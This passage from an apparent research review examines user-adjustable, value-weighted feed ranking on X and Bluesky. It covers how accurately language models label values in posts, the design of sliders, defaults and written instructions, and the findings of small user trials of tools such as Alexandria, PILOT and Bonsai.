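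For "Knowledge, informativeness", agreement was 73.3%, and the model mostly erred by marking too many posts as informative. About 27% of the posts it marked did not seem informative to the raters. At a weight of 0.5, each such mistake raises an uninformative post's score by half a point or a full point, enough to move it above every post tied at 0. The model missed only 5% of the posts that the raters considered informative, but the true rate is probably higher, because the model had already marked two-thirds of the test posts as expressing the value, which left few chances to catch its omissions.

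The researchers also measured how far the model's scores were from the raters' average. The model's mean error was 0.45 points, compared with 0.61 for a single person, and it did better than individual people on 10 of the 12 values. Some of this lead comes from the method, though. The researchers compared the model with the raters' rounded average, but compared each person with the unrounded average of the other raters. If five people rate a post 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, their average of 1.2 rounds to 1, so a model that answers 1 has no error. The four people who answered 1 are each off by 0.25 and the fifth is off by 1, for a mean human error of 0.4.

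Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ran a larger test on about 4,500 posts from X, each rated by at least four people. On the 0-to-6 scale, the model's mean error was 0.95 and a single person's was 1.07. They say the model did worse than people on three values, achievement, hedonism and stimulation, but their appendix lists personal security instead of hedonism. The gap for achievement was small, with an error of 0.98 for the model and 0.93 for a person. The overall errors can also mislead, because most posts do not express any given value. A model that always answered 0 for a rare value would have a low average error but be useless for ranking.

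The ratings came from *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), which used a different measure and reported a less favorable result. For each post, the study compared how two raters ordered the 19 values by strength, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 no relationship. Agreement averaged 0.201 between two people and 0.165 between a person and GPT-4o without extra training. These numbers are low partly because most ratings are 0, so a small change to one rating can rearrange the whole order. Epstein and colleagues therefore advise comparing them only with each other.

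The two results are compatible because a model's labels can be close to the average of several people's labels and still differ from each person's. Closeness to the average is the better test for a platform that wants one set of labels for everyone. An extension that sorts one person's feed needs labels that this person would accept, and by that standard the untrained model did worse than a stranger would.

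### Why people disagree about values in posts

Raters can disagree even when they read a post carefully. Epstein and colleagues give the example of a post pointing out that not all disabilities are visible. All the raters saw equality in it and none saw tradition, but only some saw humility, taking the post as a reminder to be humble about what we can tell from someone's appearance.

Raters' own values also affect how they label posts. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement, how important a value was to raters helped predict how they would label posts for it. Experts disagree too. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (2026), six specialists labelled Schwartz values in 12 long interviews, and their agreement was 0.389, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

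If people see different values in the same post, one set of labels cannot suit everyone. Epstein and colleagues first trained GPT-4o further on 600 posts about which raters had largely agreed, which raised its agreement with individual people from 0.165 to 0.294. They then adjusted its answers for each person, using that person's ratings on 25 calibration questions. This raised agreement to 0.334, well above the 0.201 between pairs of people. An extension could ask new users the same kind of questions, but set-up would take longer.

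### Results from newer models

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and language models have improved greatly since then. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov et al., 2026) tested 21 models, many of them newer, on 1,000 short Russian texts. The models had to choose each text's main value from an older list of ten Schwartz values. The best model, Google's Gemma-4-26B, was right 85.9% of the time. The 20 models that reliably gave usable answers were right 68.3% of the time on average, and had the right value among their top three choices 89.2% of the time.

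People gave the reference answer 78.1% of the time, so the best model scored higher than the typical person. But the reference answers came from two earlier models, and the researchers kept only texts on which those models agreed. A newer model's score therefore partly measures its agreement with the older ones, and the test leaves out many of the ambiguous posts in a real feed.

About half of the models' mistakes were between neighbouring values, twice the share that their general labelling tendencies would predict. Confusing two neighbouring values does no harm to the ranking if a user gives them the same weight, but it can do a lot if the user turns up security and turns down power. The models tended to mistake security for power, labelling protective acts as attempts to dominate, so a post about keeping a neighbourhood safe could move down that user's feed when it should have moved up.

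Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, trained a small classifier on about 45,000 sentences labelled for Schwartz's 19 values. It did better than a general language model with 72 billion parameters that was given only the written definitions, although the larger model was from 2024. Together with the gains that Epstein and colleagues got from 600 posts, this suggests that labelled examples are worth collecting. However, someone has to label examples for every value, whereas Alexandria can add a value as soon as someone writes a definition.

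### Too few posts to choose from

Even with perfect labels, the extension can only re-rank posts that X has already selected. Suppose that one post in twenty has the quality a user wants. A batch of 70 will contain three or four such posts, and after those the user will see more or less the usual feed. A pool of 270 will contain 13 or 14, enough to fill most of a page of 20. This is one reason to expect stronger effects in the Schwartz experiments, which showed only the top 20 posts from a large pool, than in everyday use of Alexandria. Alexandria could collect more posts, but users would wait longer and the model would have more to label.

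In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) built an extension that could add posts from elsewhere to Facebook, X and Reddit feeds. Piccardi and colleagues explain that added posts need working like, reply and share buttons, or people will notice that something is wrong. They add that researchers can take posts from accounts they monitor, but must keep finding accounts that reliably post suitable material. Researchers can also copy posts from other participants' feeds, but then they risk showing a private post to someone who was never meant to see it.

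If users like and share the posts that the extension moves up, X's algorithm may also start sending them more posts of that kind. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it because their experiments lasted a single session.

Browser extensions do not change the feed in the phone app, so any effect is weaker for people who use X partly on a phone. Stray and colleagues recruited only people who said they did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop computer. Results from such groups may not hold for people who mostly use their phones.

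### Sending posts to an outside company

Alexandria sends posts to OpenAI, along with the names of the values that the user has chosen. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge the privacy risk and note that most of the posts are already public. But of about 152,000 distinct English posts that Epstein and colleagues collected from people's feeds, 4% were private, and the researchers removed them. Even if the user consents, an extension that labels everything in a feed would send such posts to an outside company without their writers' consent unless it filtered them out.

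The user's settings can be sensitive too, because the library of values includes "Salvation" and "Mental health", and people's values correlate with their politics. Alexandria's database stores participants' settings and feeds under a scrambled version of their X account number, which hides their names but keeps each person's data linked.

Running the model on the user's own computer would avoid most of these problems. Piccardi and colleagues recommend this where the model is small enough, since large language models generally need a server. A small trained classifier like Yeste and Rosso's is more realistic, so users who want better privacy may have fewer values to choose from.

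### Qualities that no single post has

The formula scores each post independently. If ten people post the same joke, all ten copies score 2 and can appear one after another. X's own ranking lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, but an extension that re-orders posts by value alone discards that adjustment except among posts with tied scores. A user who turns up humour may therefore get a long run of posts from one prolific comedian.

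Alexandria has no slider that makes the feed more varied. Its "Diversity" value refers to posts that show appreciation of cultural differences, so turning it up brings more posts on that theme. Kolluri and colleagues say that ranking for qualities of the whole feed would require access to all the posts that the platform considers. An extension could make the feed somewhat more varied using the 70 posts it has from X, for example by lowering a joke's score when a similar one is already near the top. It could not add a viewpoint or subject missing from those posts.

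## How sliders and other feed controls are designed

The designer of a value-weighted feed's interface decides how many sliders users get, what they are called, their default settings and which ones new users see first. Each of these decisions makes some preferences easy to express and others hard or impossible.

Alexandria, the Schwartz system and MySky have differently designed controls. Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University built MySky, the adjustable Bluesky feed.

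### How many sliders to offer

MySky's ranking panel has three sliders, the Schwartz system has 19 and Alexandria has 78. With fewer sliders, each one has to cover more. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (2026), MySky's "Constructive" slider raises posts that show reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion or respect, and lowers those that show generalization, scapegoating, moral outrage or toxicity. A user who wants more reasoning but doesn't mind moral outrage can't use the slider to raise one without lowering the other. But MySky's designers have already decided how these nine qualities combine, so users can't accidentally count one of them several times, as they can in Alexandria.

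Kolluri and colleagues keep their long library of values manageable by showing only part of it. Alexandria's controls page has one panel for values the user has turned up, one for values turned down, and a third for the rest, which the user has to expand. Someone with six active values therefore sees six sliders, but may never find another value that would have suited them better.

The Schwartz system shows all 19 sliders at once. In one experiment, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let some people move only one to five of them. Some of these participants disliked having to choose, while some who could move all 19 felt overwhelmed. Ratings of effort did not differ significantly between the groups.

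Designers also have to decide how specific a slider should be. Alexandria offers both broad ideals such as "Freedom" and content qualities such as "Adding humor", so a user can ask for posts about social progress and for a lighter tone. Kolluri and colleagues warn that if designers keep adding narrower sliders, the collection will become a set of topic filters for things like sports and pop culture.

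### Range, step and the size of a weight

Each slider in the Schwartz system has nine positions, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.25. One movement sets both direction and strength. In Alexandria, the user first chooses whether to see more or less of a value and then sets a strength from 0.1 to 1. Because this scale has no zero, every value in the "more" or "less" panel has some effect.

The smallest available weight determines how little a preference can affect the ranking. If a user of the Schwartz system sets tradition to 1 and personal security to 0.25, a post that expresses personal security at the maximum strength of 6 scores 1.5. It ranks above a post that expresses tradition at a strength of 1, which scores 1. In Alexandria, a value with a weight of 0.1 can add at most 0.2 to a post's score, while even a weak expression of a value with a weight of 1 adds 1. Alexandria users can therefore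 give a value just enough weight to break ties, which is useful because so many posts tie.

In both systems, only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, because doubling every weight doubles every score. A user who sets three values to 0.5 gets the same feed as one who sets the same three to 1.

When only one slider is in use, any setting above zero produces the same order. Someone who moves humour up to 0.1, hoping for a slightly funnier feed, gets the same feed as someone who moves it to 1, with every joke in the batch at the top. This happens because the formula has no other term to balance against the humour score.

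Designers can fix this by adding another term to the score. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues say they could have included X's engagement score as another weighted term, but left it out because the posts had already passed through X's engagement ranking. With that term included, a humour weight of 0.1 would move a joke past posts that X had scored only slightly higher, and a weight of 1 would move it much further.

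### Where the sliders start

People who never open a settings panel get the defaults its designer chose. The sliders in the Schwartz system start at 0, so users who don't move them see X's own ranking.

MySky's default settings reflect its builders' preferences. According to *MySky*, a September 2026 post by Stray on the website of AT Protocol, the technology underlying Bluesky, engagement and constructiveness have equal weight by default. The panel shows both at 0.50 and a separate politics slider at 1.0. Users can turn constructiveness down to get something close to a conventional engagement-ranked feed, or turn engagement down to rank mainly by what the posts are like.

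DiResta and Kramer write that platforms hold "tremendous power in default settings". MySky's builders hold the same kind of power over users who don't move its sliders. They do not claim their starting point is neutral, and argue that no algorithm is free of values. Starting the sliders at 0 is not neutral either, since it keeps the platform's preferences. MySky's advantage is that users can see the default and change it.

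### Names that people understand

Psychologists' terms can confuse laypeople, so Jahanbakhsh and colleagues consulted a cultural psychologist and renamed many of Schwartz's values for their sliders. A tooltip beside each slider shows the value's definition.

| Schwartz's name | Name on the slider | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Reputation | Protecting one's public image and avoiding humiliation |
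| Resources | Wealth | Control of material and social resources |
| Interpersonal conformity | Respect | Not upsetting or harming other people |
| Universal concern | Equality | Equality, justice and protection for everyone |
| Preservation of nature | Connection to nature | Protecting the natural environment |

Few people would know what "Face" meant, so "Reputation" is a clear improvement. Other new names are easier to understand but less accurate. Someone who turns up "Connection to nature" may be hoping for photographs of mountains, but by Schwartz's definition a post campaigning against a new mine would probably score higher. Users would learn this from the tooltip only if they read it.

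Renaming a value can also make it more or less attractive. Schwartz's "self-enhancement" group, which contains achievement, power, wealth and reputation, became "Personal Growth". Some people may hesitate to ask for more self-enhancement but be happy to ask for more personal growth, even though they would get the same posts.

MySky was formerly called GreenEarth, a pun on Bluesky, but most people thought it was a feed about climate change (Stray, 2026, *GreenEarth is now MySky*).

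### Which values a newcomer sees first

Alexandria introduces its library of 78 values in stages, so that users don't have to read every definition before opening X. Kolluri and colleagues used a language model to turn each value's name and definition into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They sorted the embeddings into five clusters and took the value nearest the centre of each: "A World at Peace", "Education and Entertainment", "Knowledge, Informativeness", "Appreciation" and "Collectivism". New users can turn each of these up, turn it down or skip it.

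Alexandria then combines the answers into a single preference:

preference = average of (embedding of each chosen value × its direction)

The direction is 1 for a value the user turned up and −1 for one they turned down. Alexandria compares this preference with the embeddings of the remaining values and suggests the ten most similar. The user can turn each of these up or down, or ignore it, then goes on to the full controls page.

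The suggestions work best for people who know what they want more of. If a user turns down "Collectivism" and skips the other four values, the system represents their preference as the reverse of collectivism's embedding and suggests the ten values least like it. Someone who wants to get rid of irritating posts would probably find it more useful to see values similar to the one they turned down, since they might want to turn those down too.

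Suggesting similar values also makes double counting more likely, because a user who turns up "Knowledge, Informativeness" will probably see other values related to knowledge and may accept several.

The first five values may also get more attention because they come first. In a trial of Alexandria, 88.6% of participants with the full library set a weight for "Knowledge, Informativeness", more than for any other value. "Collectivism" tied for the value that people most often turned down. Kolluri and colleagues caution that the choice of starter values may influence what people explore, at least in a short trial. Informative posts may be popular anyway, which researchers could test by varying the starter values between newcomers.

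### Linked and independent sliders

MySky uses two kinds of slider in one panel. The upper part, "Sources", controls where the feed's posts come from. DiResta and Kramer show it set to 30% for accounts the user follows, 20% for posts those accounts liked, 25% for authors and topics the user has liked, and 25% for posts popular across the network. These sliders are linked, so raising one lowers the others. A separate control sets how old posts can be, from a few hours to a week.

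Suppose the percentages are shares of a pool of 40 posts. Accounts the user follows supply 12 posts, and the other three sources supply 28. If the user raises the first slider to 60%, followed accounts supply 24 posts, leaving 16 for the other sources. If MySky shrinks those sources in proportion, popular posts fall from 25% to about 14%, and the user sees this happen while moving the slider. A lock icon beside each slider presumably lets the user keep that share fixed. If popular posts were locked at 25%, the other two sources' combined share would have to fall from 45% to 15%.

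MySky has separate sliders for ranking posts by engagement, constructiveness and politics. Moving one leaves the others where they are, but it can still reduce their influence on the ranking. For example, a tool might multiply each post's engagement and constructiveness scores by the slider settings and add the results. Suppose a provocative post scores 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, and a thoughtful post scores 0.4 and 0.7. With both sliders set to 1, the thoughtful post ranks higher, by 1.1 to 1.0. Raising the engagement slider to 2 puts the provocative post ahead, by 1.8 to 1.5, even though the constructiveness slider hasn't moved.

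| Engagement slider | Constructiveness slider | Provocative post | Thoughtful post | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | Thoughtful |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 | Thoughtful |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.75 | Provocative |

In the second row, the user asks for more of both qualities and the order stays the same. In the third, the user raises only engagement. The constructiveness slider still reads 0.5, but constructiveness falls from 50% to 33% of the total weight, and the thoughtful post drops in the ranking. A linked pair of sliders would have shown that change in weight.

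Linked sliders also have drawbacks. A share cannot fall below zero, so a user can set something to zero but cannot push it down the feed, as they could with a negative weight. Linked sliders also become impractical as options are added. If the shares for all 78 of Alexandria's values had to add up to 100%, the average share would be 1.3%, and changing one would change the other 77.

Sliders that trade one option against another make most sense when the options compete. For example, a popular post from a stranger can take a place in the pool of candidate posts that a friend's post would otherwise have filled. Engagement and constructiveness compete less directly, because one post can have plenty of both.

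Schwartz's values fall somewhere in between. Achievement and caring are opposites on his circle, yet the Schwartz system allows a user to set both to 1. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that their independent sliders hid some of these conflicts. But linking opposite values would rule out reasonable requests. They imagine a user who turns up caring and turns down most self-enhancing values, but makes an exception for achievement because she likes to hear how her colleagues are doing. It might be better to keep the sliders independent and show users which posts rise and fall when they move one. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest using examples this way.

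### Controls inside the feed

If the controls are on a separate page, users have to remember what annoyed them until they get there. Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds*, tried to avoid this with PILOT, a modified version of Bluesky's web client. While the user has its control panel open, PILOT highlights the author and certain keywords in every post. Clicking a highlight opens a small editor with that name or word already filled in, where the user can raise or lower its priority or filter it out.

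PILOT builds a feed from other Bluesky feeds that the user chooses, and it collects and sorts 500 posts at a time. With priority sorting, it orders them by a formula that Choi and Chandrasekharan adapted from the news site Hacker News:

priority = −log(2 + age in hours) + user's weights

One part of a post's score falls as the post gets older, quickly at first and then more slowly. The other part adds or subtracts points for each author or keyword the user has weighted. If the user sets no weights, the feed is chronological.

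One of their examples gives posts that mention "HCI" (human-computer interaction) a weight of +4. How long this keeps a post ahead of newer ones depends on the base of the logarithm, which they do not specify. With the natural logarithm, the default in most programming languages, a brand-new post without the keyword has a priority of −log(2), or −0.69. A post with the keyword falls to the same priority when 4 − log(2 + age) = −0.69, at an age of about 107 hours. It therefore stays ahead of brand-new posts without the keyword for about four and a half days.

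| Weight | How long a post stays ahead of brand-new posts without the keyword |
|---|---|
| +1 | 3.4 hours |
| +2 | 13 hours |
| +4 | 4.5 days |
| +5 | 12 days |
| +10 | 5 years |

A single weight in PILOT is meaningful on its own, unlike one in the Schwartz system, because its effect is balanced against the age of the posts. But few people would guess that the effect of +2 lasts half a day and that of +10 lasts five years. In a study with seven participants, one changed weights only by 1 at a time, while three were comfortable with changes of 5 or more. Two, including one who had given herself the top rating for familiarity with programming, had difficulty working out how large a weight they needed.

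Two participants tried extreme weights such as 50 and 10,000 to see what would happen. Such weights would often have the same effect as +4. If the 500 posts in a batch all come from the past 24 hours, the newest and oldest differ by only about 2.6 points before weighting, so any weight larger than that on a single keyword puts every post with that keyword above all the others. A slider marked in hours or days would be easier to use than one marked in points.

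PILOT also shows how it calculated each post's priority. Two of the seven participants found that this helped them understand their settings. MySky has a similar panel, "Why Am I Seeing This?", which shows where a post came from and how much each part of the ranking contributed to its position. Explanations like these could help people who set value weights notice when the ranking counts one quality several times.

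PILOT relies on names and keywords, which describe posts only crudely. One participant wanted less politics but could not find the right words to exclude, so she lowered the priority of particular authors instead, which would also have pushed down their posts on other subjects. Choi and Chandrasekharan suggest adding classifiers for qualities such as topic and sentiment, and showing the resulting labels on posts. A user could then see that the model had labelled a post "achievement" and immediately correct the label if it was wrong.

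Editing a feed while reading it also takes effort. One participant, who often uses social media to relax, was glad to be able to ignore the controls, while another would have kept them open all the time. PILOT lets people create several feeds, each with its own tab. People who want different things depending on mood or purpose, such as politics in the morning and book recommendations at night, can simply switch tabs instead of changing weights.

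Separate controls also have a social advantage. On most platforms, liking a post both sends its author a signal and influences the user's feed. Wiggins (2026), in *A Bluesky feed for one*, describes training a personal feed on past likes and learning that many of them were social gestures. PILOT keeps its controls separate from likes, and one participant appreciated being able to exclude authors from a feed without blocking them and seeming unkind.

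### Instructions in plain language

Instead of moving sliders, users could describe in writing what they want to see. Tech and Social Cohesion gives three examples of what people might one day tell MySky: more local news and less sports; the same amount of politics but with less outrage; and thoughtful arguments from people outside their usual circle.

Sliders could handle the first request if the menu had the right ones, and the second if the user wanted less outrage everywhere. But a user who dislikes outrage about politics and enjoys it about football is making a conditional request, which a weighted sum cannot express. The third request depends on who wrote the post and whom the user usually reads, so a model cannot evaluate it from the post alone.

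Separate weights on caring and politics cannot produce the right ranking for a user who wants caring only in political posts. A caring political post should rank above an otherwise identical uncaring one, which requires a weight on caring greater than zero. But a caring post about gardening should tie with an otherwise identical uncaring one, which requires that weight to be exactly zero. The weight on politics does not help because it adds the same amount to both posts in each pair.

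Designers could add a rule that combines values, such as "caring *and* politics", and applies only to posts that have both. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues propose such rules, along with groups of values that users often want together. Written instructions are more flexible, because users do not need to find the relevant values or learn how to combine them.

Bluesky's app Attie already builds custom feeds from instructions that users type as if to a chatbot, according to Perez's *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds*. MySky's developers plan a more limited feature, in which a language model would score each post against the user's own description of a good feed, and MySky would combine that score with its others. This would handle conditions, since the model could apply the whole description at once. The user would still need to set how much the score counts relative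 to engagement.

Written instructions are often vague about amounts. "Less outrage" could mean a slider setting of −0.25 or −1. A user who moves a slider from −0.5 to −0.75 knows which way the feed should change, but someone who changes "less outrage" to "much less outrage" can't be sure that the model will treat the two differently. A list of values can also suggest something that the user had not considered, which an empty text box can't do. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues leave open whether a text box or a conversation with several questions would help people think more clearly about their preferences.

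The methods can be combined. A user could describe a feed in words, review the slider settings that a model generates from that description, and adjust any that seem wrong. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also suggest a button for marking a post that "aligns with my values", which would refine the weights gradually without making the user start again.

### Limits on what users can choose

Most of these designs are meant to give users more control, but their designers also worry about how people will use it. People's values correlate with their politics, so users who turn up the values they favour may see fewer posts from people with opposing politics. Kolluri and colleagues call this a "values-based filter bubble" and recommend features that encourage people to read more widely, but do not specify any.

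Jahanbakhsh and colleagues propose that a platform could let users change how common a value is in their feed, but only within a range based on everyone else's feeds. For example, suppose tradition appears in 4% of posts in the feed at the 10th percentile and 30% at the 90th. If the platform used those percentiles as limits, a user who set tradition to −1 would still see it in about 4% of posts, and a user who set it to 1 would see it in at most 30%.

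Such a rule limits the resulting feed rather than the slider's position. The same weight can remove nearly every traditional post from one person's feed and few from another's, depending on which posts are available to each, so the platform would have to measure each feed and adjust the ranking until the feed fell within the range. An extension such as Alexandria could not easily do this, because it has access only to the feeds of people who install it.

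The range also needs a justification. If most people still use engagement ranking, limits based on the population's feeds would reflect what engagement ranking favours and keep users close to the pattern they were trying to escape. If many people then turned a value down, the limits would shift too. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest setting the limits by democratic methods. They also worry that platforms or governments could use value-based ranking to impose values on people, and whoever set the limits would have some of that power.

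A less restrictive option is "bridging", which promotes posts that people on different sides appreciate. A user who had turned tradition down would still see some traditional posts, but mainly those that readers who do not share the value also tend to like. As a milder safeguard, MySky penalizes repeated authors and topics, which prevents one person or news story from taking over the feed whatever the other settings are.

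Limits also suit some values better than others. There is a reasonable public-interest argument for occasionally showing people posts that express values they dislike, such as tradition or equality. But a minimum for hostility would force someone who had suffered months of online abuse to keep seeing hostile posts.

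## What people choose and say in short trials

Several teams have tested controls like these on small groups of volunteers, who built or re-ranked a feed and then described the experience. Kolluri and colleagues ran two such studies of Alexandria, and Choi and Chandrasekharan ran one of PILOT. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial of a tool that builds Bluesky feeds from written descriptions.

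| Trial | People | Time with the tool | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexandria, interviews | 12 | Part of a 30–45-minute interview | $20 |
| Alexandria, usage records | 257 | 10 minutes after set-up | $5 |
| PILOT | 7 | Part of a one-hour session | $20 |
| Bonsai | 15 | 6 to 25 days | $50 |

None of these trials had a group that kept its ordinary feed, so they are weak evidence on whether people prefer the new posts. They are better evidence of what people ask for and whether they like being able to ask.

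### Interviews about Alexandria

Kolluri and colleagues recruited 12 American X users through posts on X and through Prolific, a site where people do paid research tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of the six frameworks behind Alexandria, without mentioning that a larger library existed. Participants re-ranked their own feeds using only the values in that framework, then did the same with all 78 values and compared the two.

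Ten of the 12 participants preferred the full library to the smaller menu. The order of the tasks probably contributed to this preference, since everyone used the library second, after some practice and after the interviewer had asked which values were missing from the smaller menu. The comparison would have been fairer if half the participants had started with the library.

Participants liked being able to change a setting and see the result at once. One found her first choices from the full library filled her feed with politics. She worked out which values might be causing this, changed her settings and noticed "a big difference". People who had used X's "Not interested" button said its effects did not last.

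Many participants started with no particular values in mind, and reading the menu made them think about what they were seeing. One saw "obedient", thought of "trad wife" videos, which promote traditional roles for wives, and decided they were not for her. The finished library has no value called "obedient", so she probably found it in the smaller menu, which suggests that people can learn about their preferences from a short list too.

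Some of the values' names confused people. One participant called certain values "kind of ambiguous", and another found that the extra values in the full library made more sense or seemed more concrete. A larger library helps because someone who can't interpret one value can choose another.

According to the paper, interviewers asked people how satisfied they were with the feeds they had made, but the satisfaction question in the published script is about the "customization options". Other questions cover whether people felt in control and how well the feed reflected their values. None covers whether they would rather read the new feed than the old one, so the praise is mainly evidence that people were satisfied with their control over the feed.

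### Which values people raised and lowered

For their second study, Kolluri and colleagues recruited 257 American X users on Prolific. They gave 44 the full library and the other 213 one of the six frameworks, each with 6 to 32 values. After setting up the extension, participants had ten minutes to change their value settings and look at the results. They re-ranked their feeds 6.8 times on average. Kolluri and colleagues do not say whether this count includes the automatic re-rankings triggered by scrolling.

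Of the 44 people with the full library, 32 raised "Knowledge, informativeness", 25 raised "Usefulness" and 24 raised "Wisdom". They most often lowered "Spam, Reposts, Bots" and "Collectivism" (19 people each), followed by "Adherence to norms" and "A world at peace" (18 each).

According to the appendix, 22 people raised "Adding humor" and only two lowered it, so a platform could probably give everyone somewhat more humour and please far more people than it annoyed. People were more divided on "A sense of accomplishment", which 15 raised, 11 lowered and 18 left alone. Any single setting would go against the wishes of a sizeable group, which is a good reason to let users choose. The figures do not show how many people are tired of boasting, though, because this value's definition does not cover it.

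The paper lists 16 values that had clear support or opposition in both the full-library and single-framework groups. Humour is not on the list, although its average weight was 0.45 in the first group and 0.72 in the second. The omission looks like an error. "Adding humor" came from the Weibo framework, and the paper reports that no value from that framework had an average significantly different from zero, which is hard to reconcile with 0.72.

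"Cheerful" had a mean weight of 0.47 among people with the full library. Judging by the counts, the typical user probably did not move the slider about halfway.

| Value | Raised by | Lowered by | (Raised − lowered) ÷ 44 | Mean weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 22 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Adding humor | 22 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Usefulness | 25 | 8 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Wisdom | 24 | 9 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
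| Equality | 16 | 13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Collectivism | 15 | 19 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Adherence to norms | 5 | 18 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Spam, Reposts, Bots | 4 | 19 | −0.34 | −0.33 |

The last two columns are almost identical, as one would expect if nearly everyone who set a value used full strength, 1 or −1. Half the participants wanted as much cheerfulness as possible, and most of the rest left that slider alone. Another possible explanation is that the researchers averaged the direction of each choice instead of the slider's position. If people did use full strength, buttons for "more" and "less" would have served them as well as sliders, at least for the first ten minutes.

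Participants with the full library, who were paid for 20 minutes of work, set an average of 38 of the 78 values and re-ranked their feeds 6.5 times. That is about one re-ranking for every six values, so they could seldom have seen what any one value did.

Even the least popular value, "Committing", received a weight from 14 people. Kolluri and colleagues take this as a sign that people's diverse preferences require a large library of values. But those 14 people may simply have set every value in the library. If they did, and the other 30 set about 20 each, the average number of values set per person would match the published results, and the spread would be almost the same. Readers can't tell from those results whether this happened, but anyone who set all 78 values in 20 minutes was probably not expressing 78 considered preferences.

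The starter screen may have steered some of these choices. All five of its values were among the eight that participants used most, and people who raised knowledge there probably got the other three, "Wisdom", "Usefulness" and "Helpful", as suggestions. But people in the single-framework groups, who had no starter screen, also gave high average weights to "Wisdom" (0.68), "Knowledgeable People" (0.65) and "Usefulness" (0.45), so the screen can't fully explain the demand for informative posts. Some people may also have asked for wisdom because it is admirable to want it.

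### Why weights fall when the menu grows

For 18 values, the average weight differed significantly between people with the full library and people with a single framework. For 17 of them, it was closer to zero with the full library. Humour averaged 0.72 with a single framework and 0.45 with the full library, while equality averaged 0.50 and 0.07, respectively.

Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people with more options choose more specific ones. Someone who wants to see people treat each other decently might settle for "Equality" on a short list. In the full library, they could instead choose "Care, compassion, empathy" (average weight 0.30), "Broadminded" (0.23) or "Tolerance, constructive discourse" (0.13).

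This could explain the result for humour. Twenty of the 44 people with the full library gave it no weight, and some may have chosen "Cheerful" instead. They may equally have run out of time or patience before reaching humour, since they had far more values to look through in the same ten minutes.

That explanation is a poor fit for equality. Twenty-nine of the 44 people set a weight for it, and 13 of them lowered it. A person who has found a better word for what they want has no reason to ask for less of the original. "A world at peace" is a more extreme case. Its average fell from 0.62 to −0.02, yet it was the second most used value in the library. Seventeen people raised it and 18 lowered it, so the average fell because people disagreed about the value, not because they had moved on to something more specific.

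The starter screen may partly explain why people turned "A world at peace" down. It showed that value beside four unrelated ones, so some people may have meant that peace mattered less to them than knowledge. Others may have wanted less news about wars.

Some caution is also needed because, with 78 comparisons at the usual significance threshold, about four would look significant by chance. The paper mentions correcting for this in its other tests but not in these. However, chance is unlikely to explain why 17 of the 18 moved in the same direction.

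There is more direct evidence that short menus leave out values people want. People in the single-framework groups gave 84 answers naming values they had wanted but could not find. Two researchers checked these against the full library and agreed that 55 had a counterpart there. For example, one person had asked for progressive values, human rights, art and literature, which the researchers matched to "Equality", "Tolerance", "A world of beauty" and "Imaginative". Such judgements leave a lot of room for interpretation, and the researchers' agreement was only moderate (0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Some of the values people wanted, including "great wealth accumulation" and "queerness", had no counterpart even among 78 values.

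### Keywords and authors in PILOT

Choi and Chandrasekharan recruited seven people through university Slack workspaces. Six worked in or were studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and four had never used Bluesky. After a tutorial, participants spent 15 to 20 minutes building a feed while thinking aloud, tried any features they had missed and then started a second feed.

All seven participants said that PILOT gave them a greater sense of agency. Three credited the immediate feedback, saying they became more confident when they changed a setting and saw the feed change. Participants also reported thinking harder about their feeds. One read posts more carefully because PILOT highlighted words in them, and began to notice what made a post more or less desirable.

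People with the same controls used them in opposite ways. One participant avoided filters for fear of missing something good, and preferred to move posts up or down by small amounts. Two others relied on filters that showed only posts containing words they chose, in effect using the feed as a search engine, and one of them liked filters because their effect is "binary". Alexandria only moves posts up or down, so people who want to remove certain posts, or to see only posts about one subject, might be disappointed with it however well it ranks.

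All seven participants reported greater agency, but they were unusually comfortable with software. Five rated their familiarity with programming or automation at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants compared PILOT with their memories of Instagram, TikTok and other services, and those new to Bluesky had no ordinary Bluesky feed to compare it with.

### Written intentions in Bonsai

Bonsai users first describe the feed they want. A language model turns the description into a list of sources, such as accounts, hashtags and existing feeds, and a list of preferences. Users can edit both lists, and they mark each preference as "strongly preferred", "preferred", "shown less often" or "never shown". GPT-4o then scores every candidate post for relevance from 0 to 10. Posts that match a strong preference should get at least 8, and Bonsai removes posts that score 0.

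Bonsai ranks the remaining posts separately by relevance, recency and popularity, then combines the three rankings using weights from one of four presets the user can choose. Because Bonsai collects posts from sources the user has approved, it depends less than Alexandria does on what a platform's algorithm has already selected.

El Malki and colleagues recruited 15 Bluesky users, 14 of them academics, in July and August 2025. They interviewed each person before and after a trial that lasted a median of 11 days. Participants built 36 feeds and regenerated them by hand 103 times.

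All of those feeds concerned at least one topic, such as quantum computing, college basketball or video game development. People also asked for particular formats or media in 23 feeds, and 15 feeds had instructions to remove or reduce something. For example, one participant wanted to avoid "outrage-farming", and another wanted no mention of the United States. People who can ask for anything apparently think first of topics, which a menu of values does not cover. Bonsai's wording encourages this, though, because its two preference lists are headed "Include posts about" and "Limit posts about".

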